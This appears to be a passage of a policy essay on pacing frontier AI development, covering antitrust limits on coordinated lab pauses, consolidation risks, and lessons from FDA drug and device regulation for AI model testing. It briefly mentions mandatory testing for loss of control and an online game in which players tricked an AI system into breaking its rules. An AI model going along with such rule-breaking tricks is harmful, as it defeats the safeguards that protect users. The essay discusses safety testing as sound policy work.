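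In the same model, waiting before using a new AI system for AI research has a larger effect. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. All these figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that the pause that loses a lab the most sales may not be the one that delays automation the most.

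Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, even a few American labs could not make the risk that small by agreeing among themselves. Amodei seems to expect that a shorter slowdown would be enough, and rejects a full stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to align very capable AI, which nobody knows.

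### What US law allows

The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, so courts won't consider any justification for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as illegal per se, because the labs would be agreeing to limit their output.

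A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled that under the Sherman Act, an industry can't defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, since a disaster would mostly harm people who never bought anything from them. But few companies would want to spend years in court finding out, especially since a company that loses can owe three times the damage it caused.

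The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how the labs design it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone finds a way to make them safe. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the labs to pause carries the most risk. Felstead considers it more defensible for each lab to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Even then, one lab's failed test would restrict another lab's output.

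According to the theory of agreements, a pause will hold if the labs define it clearly, check on one another and punish cheating. But in court, each of those features would help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Shared safety standards are less risky, because they usually leave each lab free to decide how much to develop. Companies can still break the law by using a standard against a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court ruled that they were not immune from the antitrust laws. Labs that wrote a standard only their own models could meet might also face antitrust liability.

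Antitrust law gives labs the most freedom to share information about dangers. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes several existing protections. A 2015 exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats might already cover some AI research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act ensures that courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual harm. It expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would protect two labs that tested a model together but not two that agreed to stop training one. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, though only ones already public.

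In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they had issued in 2000. By July 2026 they were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the meantime, labs can ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before they carry it out.

### Should the labs get an exemption?

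Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. AI companies have also approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to provide one.

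The argument for an exemption is that legal uncertainty alone can stop useful cooperation. Suppose sharing a newly discovered flaw would prevent an expected $500 million of harm, nearly all of it to outsiders, and would benefit the lab itself by $5 million. If the lab's lawyers see a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $1 billion, the expected legal cost is $10 million, twice the lab's benefit, so it will stay silent. Felstead favours narrow protection over a general exemption, with conditions that keep it from covering ordinary collusion. He suggests, for example, that Congress could allow limits on output that respond to a specific danger, expire after a set time and are open to review.

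The main argument against an exemption is that a slowdown could be profitable even if it made nobody safer. In the earlier Sutton example, four companies each spend $40 billion on development because their rivals do. If all four agreed to cut that to $30 billion, each would save $10 billion and keep its customers, but the customers would get worse products. The more the labs have to spend to keep up with one another, the more they could save this way. Take-or-pay contracts would reduce the saving.

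*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Wanting both isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a lab may prefer a law that binds everyone and want permission to coordinate until there is one.

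Others think the labs don't need an antitrust exemption for most of what they propose. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

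Federal guidance is probably enough for shared tests and warnings about flaws, where the legal risk was already modest. It does less for a joint pause, because it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. For a pause, a law requiring every developer to stop at a defined danger threshold would work better than an exemption. A company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals, and the law would also bind American labs that would never have joined a voluntary agreement. Congress would choose the threshold, and it has less reason than the labs to set it where it saves them money.

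### Fewer labs as a safety policy

If two labs can keep an agreement more easily than four, a government might be tempted to let labs merge, or to stop worrying when some fail. It could also supervise two labs more closely than four with the same number of inspectors.

But the remaining labs would have more power over everyone else, including the government. A regulator with four labs to compare can see that one tests its models for three months and ask the others why they don't. With only one lab, it has to take the company's word for what is practical. A government that relied on that lab for its own computer systems might also hesitate to penalise it. Karpf already thinks the public entrusts Amodei with too much power, and a merger would give even more to whoever ran the combined lab.

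Consolidation also creates a single point of failure. Suppose each lab has a 2% chance per year of a fault that shuts down its models, and each business relies on just one lab. With a single lab, the chance that all businesses lose their AI at once is 2% per year. With four labs that have equal shares of businesses and unrelated faults, the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, but each failure affects only a quarter of businesses, and a total shutdown is extremely unlikely.

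The same arithmetic favours fewer labs if one fault could cause a disaster for everyone. A stolen model could do as much damage whether its developer had a quarter of the market or all of it, so the relevant figure is then the 7.8%. The case for or against consolidation therefore depends largely on which kind of failure is the greater danger. The usual argument about single points of failure covers only failures whose damage depends on the developer's market share.

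A merged lab could also develop AI faster. Suppose two labs each spend $20 billion a year on research, and half of each budget goes to experiments that the other lab also runs. Together they could do the same work for $30 billion and spend the other $10 billion on further research. The merged lab would have one fewer rival, so it might choose to go slower instead, but with Chinese labs a few months behind, it might well not.

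Competition can also spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that other companies then became much more interested in those practices. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible, and it works only if there are rivals for employees to turn down. A researcher who thinks her employer is reckless is also freer to object if she can get a similar job elsewhere.

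A merger would also be harder to undo than a mistaken pause. Faster compliance checks could help four labs keep an agreement without merging.

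## Do costly safety rules favour the largest developers?

A law could bind every American lab without the antitrust risk of a private agreement, but much of the cost of complying with it is fixed. A required test that costs $50 million would take 0.5% of the revenue of a developer with $10 billion in annual sales and 50% of the revenue of one with $100 million. The larger developer could recover the cost by raising its prices by 0.5%, while the smaller one would have to raise them by 50% without losing any customers.

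A cost of this size would be a minor expense for frontier labs. OpenAI spent nearly 400 times as much on research and development in 2025. But the test would cost nearly ten times what DeepSeek reported spending to train V3, so it would most burden the fast followers that bring prices down.

A government could spread the cost of the tests by charging both developers in the example 1% of their revenue, which would raise $101 million, enough to pay for both tests. The burden of delay is harder to share, because a lab with several models on sale keeps earning while a regulator examines its next one, but a start-up that has $300 million and spends $40 million a month runs out of money in seven and a half months.

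### The 1962 drug amendments

From 1938, US drug companies had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the agency didn't object within a fixed time. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Companies then also had to prove that a drug worked, and they couldn't sell it until the FDA approved it. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

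In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) reports that the number of new drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. The fall had begun before the 1962 amendments, so Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market and the number of drugs already available. This relationship explained the earlier fall and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He attributed the whole gap between the predicted and actual numbers to the amendments. By his estimates, as Seidman summarises them, consumers saved about $100 million a year on useless drugs but lost $350–450 million from having fewer drugs, less information and weaker competition.

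But Peltzman's method counts the effects of other changes in the same period as effects of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) note in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, safety science had become more expensive, and researchers might have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. All of this applied in Britain too, but Britain didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971.

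Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. That suggests US regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and more detailed estimates by Grabowski and colleagues range from 1.8 to 2.3 times. The true effect could be larger, because Britain also tightened its rules somewhat and British companies had to meet US rules to sell in the United States. But the British figures start only in 1960, so the comparison depends heavily on data from 1960 and 1961.

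According to Katz's *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (2007), the historian Peter Temin objected that the amendments took effect too gradually to explain such a sudden fall. The timing partly supports him. New drugs had already fallen to 17 a year by 1963–66, but the FDA's average approval time, 7 months in 1962, did not reach 27 months until after 1967. Still, companies could have dropped weak drugs as soon as they knew they would have to prove effectiveness. Approvals recovered to 27.4 a year in the 1990s, when that requirement still applied.

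### Small and large drug companies

The following figures come from Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), which measures a company's share of innovation by the sales of its new drugs in their first three years.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies with at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of innovation (%) | 24.0 | 25.0 | 48.7 |
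| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales (%) | 26.5 | 24.0 | 26.1 |

The fall in the number of companies is weak evidence of concentration by itself, because the number of drugs fell even faster. The four largest companies' share of innovation is better evidence. It nearly doubled while their share of sales hardly changed. But with only 76 new drugs, a few best-sellers could account for much of the increase.

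Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared small and large companies, again using Britain as a control. Smaller companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest apparently gained, because weaker competition raised their sales by more than their modest loss of productivity cost them. The weaknesses of the British comparison apply here too. The result would also be less worrying if small companies had been selling most of the ineffective drugs, but this probably explains only part of the gap, because expert ratings that Peltzman collected suggest that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective even before 1962.

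*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows that even a neutral regulator can favour an industry's big companies. Many economists would take such favouritism as a sign of regulatory capture, in which those companies bend the rules in their favour. In Carpenter's model, the regulator keeps studying a product until it is confident enough to approve it. It already knows a lot about companies that apply often, so it decides on their products sooner, even if their safety record is below average. A US regulator would similarly know OpenAI's models better than those of a lab applying for the first time, and a ban on lobbying wouldn't remove that advantage.

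More recent evidence comes from medical devices, which the FDA sorts into three classes by risk. Getting a device approved costs an average of $75 million in the strictest class and $24 million in the middle one, according to a survey cited in *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025). Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved a type of device to a less strict class. After moves from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140–315% compared with similar devices. Small, inexperienced companies responded most, and serious injuries and other severe events didn't rise significantly.

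Severe adverse events fell after medical devices moved from the FDA's middle regulatory class to its least strict. Rogers attributes the fall to companies having more to fear from lawsuits once they lost a legal defence that FDA clearance had given them. The improvement came mainly from larger companies, which fits Shavell's argument that a company with few assets has less to lose in court.

The underlying numbers are less dramatic than the percentages. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, reports that leaving the strictest class added 2.3 new devices a year to a base of 0.5, and that only about 30% came from companies new to the field. These were also established devices. Rogers finds that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a device can fail may increase the danger. Frontier models are much closer to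 that stage than contact lenses were.

### What a small company gains from approval

Regulatory approval can be worth more to an unknown company than to a famous one. Suppose patients would pay $100 for a drug that works and nothing for one that doesn't. If they think half the drugs from unknown companies work, they will pay at most $50 for one. An unknown company whose working drug costs $60 to develop and supply will leave the market, which raises the share of drugs that don't work and lowers the price further. A famous company can charge $90 if patients think nine in ten of its drugs work. If a regulator certifies that both companies' drugs work, the unknown company can charge $50 more and the famous one only $10 more.

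Katz argues that drug regulation provides this service, and that most studies of the regulation's costs leave this benefit out. He doesn't measure how much the service is worth. Peltzman had reasoned in a footnote that if certification were worth more to drug companies than it cost them, the number of new drugs should have risen after 1962. It fell, which suggests that the costs were larger, at least in the first few years.

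An AI developer would probably gain less from certification than a drug company does. Patients learn from a drug's approval that it works and is reasonably safe for them. But a bank learns very little about whether a model will make mistakes in the bank's accounts if the model is only certified not to help anyone build a biological weapon. An unknown developer would gain more from a test that also covered reliability.

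Requiring a test also removes the advantage of skipping it. The lab in the earlier example lost $800 million for each month it spent testing while its rivals caught up. If its rivals have to spend as long on the same test, its lead stays the same. A small developer that tests carefully no longer loses customers to a large one that doesn't. But releasing first is still profitable, so labs would rush to submit their models for testing instead of rushing to release them.

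The first product of its kind may also take longer to review. Ariel Stern found that new kinds of medical device spend about 34% longer in approval than the first follower, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. If a leading lab's review took four months and its follower's took three, the rule would favour the follower by cutting a six-month lead to five.

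### Proposals for testing AI models

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, or have it withdrawn. Amodei based the proposal on the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. He writes that Anthropic previously supported only transparency laws, because rules written before the risks were clear might have been burdensome and missed the real dangers.

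Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, and they soon did. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller compared the plan to letting brand-name drug makers design an approval process so expensive that no generic could enter the market. He argued that only rich companies could afford the tests and that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with the rules.

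The start-up is a weak example, because ten people rarely train a model large enough to cross the threshold. Miller's argument is stronger for open-weight developers. A company that gives its model away may train a very large one and still have little revenue to pay for tests. It may also face a stricter test, since it can't withdraw the model later.

Laws can exempt smaller developers. California's SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic supported, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the developer with $100 million in the opening example would be exempt from them.

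Exempting companies with low revenue makes sense for a duty to publish documents. It makes much less sense for a duty to check whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous. A threshold based on computing power tracks the danger more closely, but it goes out of date. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then in two years a model can match one that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today with an eighth of the computing power, and a law with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> will not cover it. Testing small developers' models at public expense would avoid both problems.

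By early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals to consider, according to the AI policy publication Transformer. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government block dangerous models without requiring its approval for every release.

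A safety rule can let a regulator block a product or require the regulator to approve it before sale, a difference that resembles the 1962 change in US drug law. If the regulator can only block, products go on sale unless it objects, so an understaffed agency will let dangerous ones through. If every product needs approval, the same agency delays every developer, and those with the least money suffer most. A country that requires approval therefore needs to pay for enough reviewers if it wants small developers to survive.

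### Where drug approval fits AI poorly

Drug companies test a drug for a specific disease in a specific group of patients, and a significant change to the drug requires new studies. A general model isn't limited to specific uses or users, and its developer may change it every few weeks. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* suggests limiting the uses for which developers may sell a model, so that tests can reach a conclusion. That would make testing easier but remove much of what customers pay for.

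Drug trials also aren't designed to find people who want to use the product as a weapon. One team of experts may fail to get dangerous help from a model when another would have succeeded. To be 95% confident that fewer than one team in 1,000 could succeed, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a single success. (If one team in 1,000 could succeed, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be about 5%.)

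*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* puts the cost of such a test at about $3 billion, if each team has $1 million to spend. That is 4% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, and 30 times the revenue of the small developer in the opening example. Testing against amateurs is much cheaper. An online game that challenged players to trick an AI system into breaking its rules attracted more than a million sessions. How much a testing law favours large developers therefore depends greatly on which attackers it requires them to test against, and how certain the results must be.

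*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but lists several steps they should take first. That order seems sensible, because if a regulator can't yet tell a dangerous model from a safe one, developers will pay for tests that give the public little protection.

### Rewards instead of penalties

Drug law also rewards companies for research they would otherwise neglect. Since 1997, a company that studies a drug in children at the FDA's request can get six more months of protection from generic copies. The company earns the extension by doing the study properly, even if the drug does not work in children.

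Companies have studied more than 200 drugs in response to the offer, but the size of the reward has little to do with how much children benefit. In the earlier example, a drug with $1 billion in annual sales lost 85% of them when generics arrived, so six more months without generics are worth about $425 million in sales. Jennifer Li and colleagues examined nine drugs in 2007 and found that company results ranged from a loss of about $9 million to a gain of more than $500 million. Patients and insurers fund the reward because they have to wait longer for cheap generics.

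Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug against certain neglected tropical diseases has received a priority review voucher, which cuts the target time for reviewing another drug from ten months to six. Congress later added rare childhood diseases. Companies can sell their vouchers, and one went for $350 million in 2015, though later prices were often closer to $100 million.

The evidence that vouchers led to new drugs is weak. Novartis received the first one for a malaria drug it had already sold abroad for years. Thomas Hwang and colleagues found in 2019 that the childhood-disease vouchers hadn't changed how many drugs started or completed clinical trials, although drugs moved from phase 1 to phase 2 faster.

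An AI lab has no legal exclusivity to extend, and if Congress created some, the larger prize might intensify the race.

A voucher for a shorter safety review would work only if the law required a review that took some time. If being ahead is worth $800 million a month to a leading lab, shortening its review by two months could be worth $1.6 billion. A small company that solved an important safety problem could sell its voucher to that lab. But the lab would use it to hurry the review of its most powerful model, which is probably the one that most needs a careful review. It would be safer to offer a voucher that moved a model to the front of the queue but still required a full review.

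Money or free computing time would be a simpler reward and would help small developers most. A $100 million prize equals a year's revenue for the smaller developer in the opening example and 1% of revenue for the larger one. Following the example of the children's drug programme, a developer could earn the money by letting outsiders test its model thoroughly and publish what they found, whatever the result. It would then have less reason to hide a bad result.
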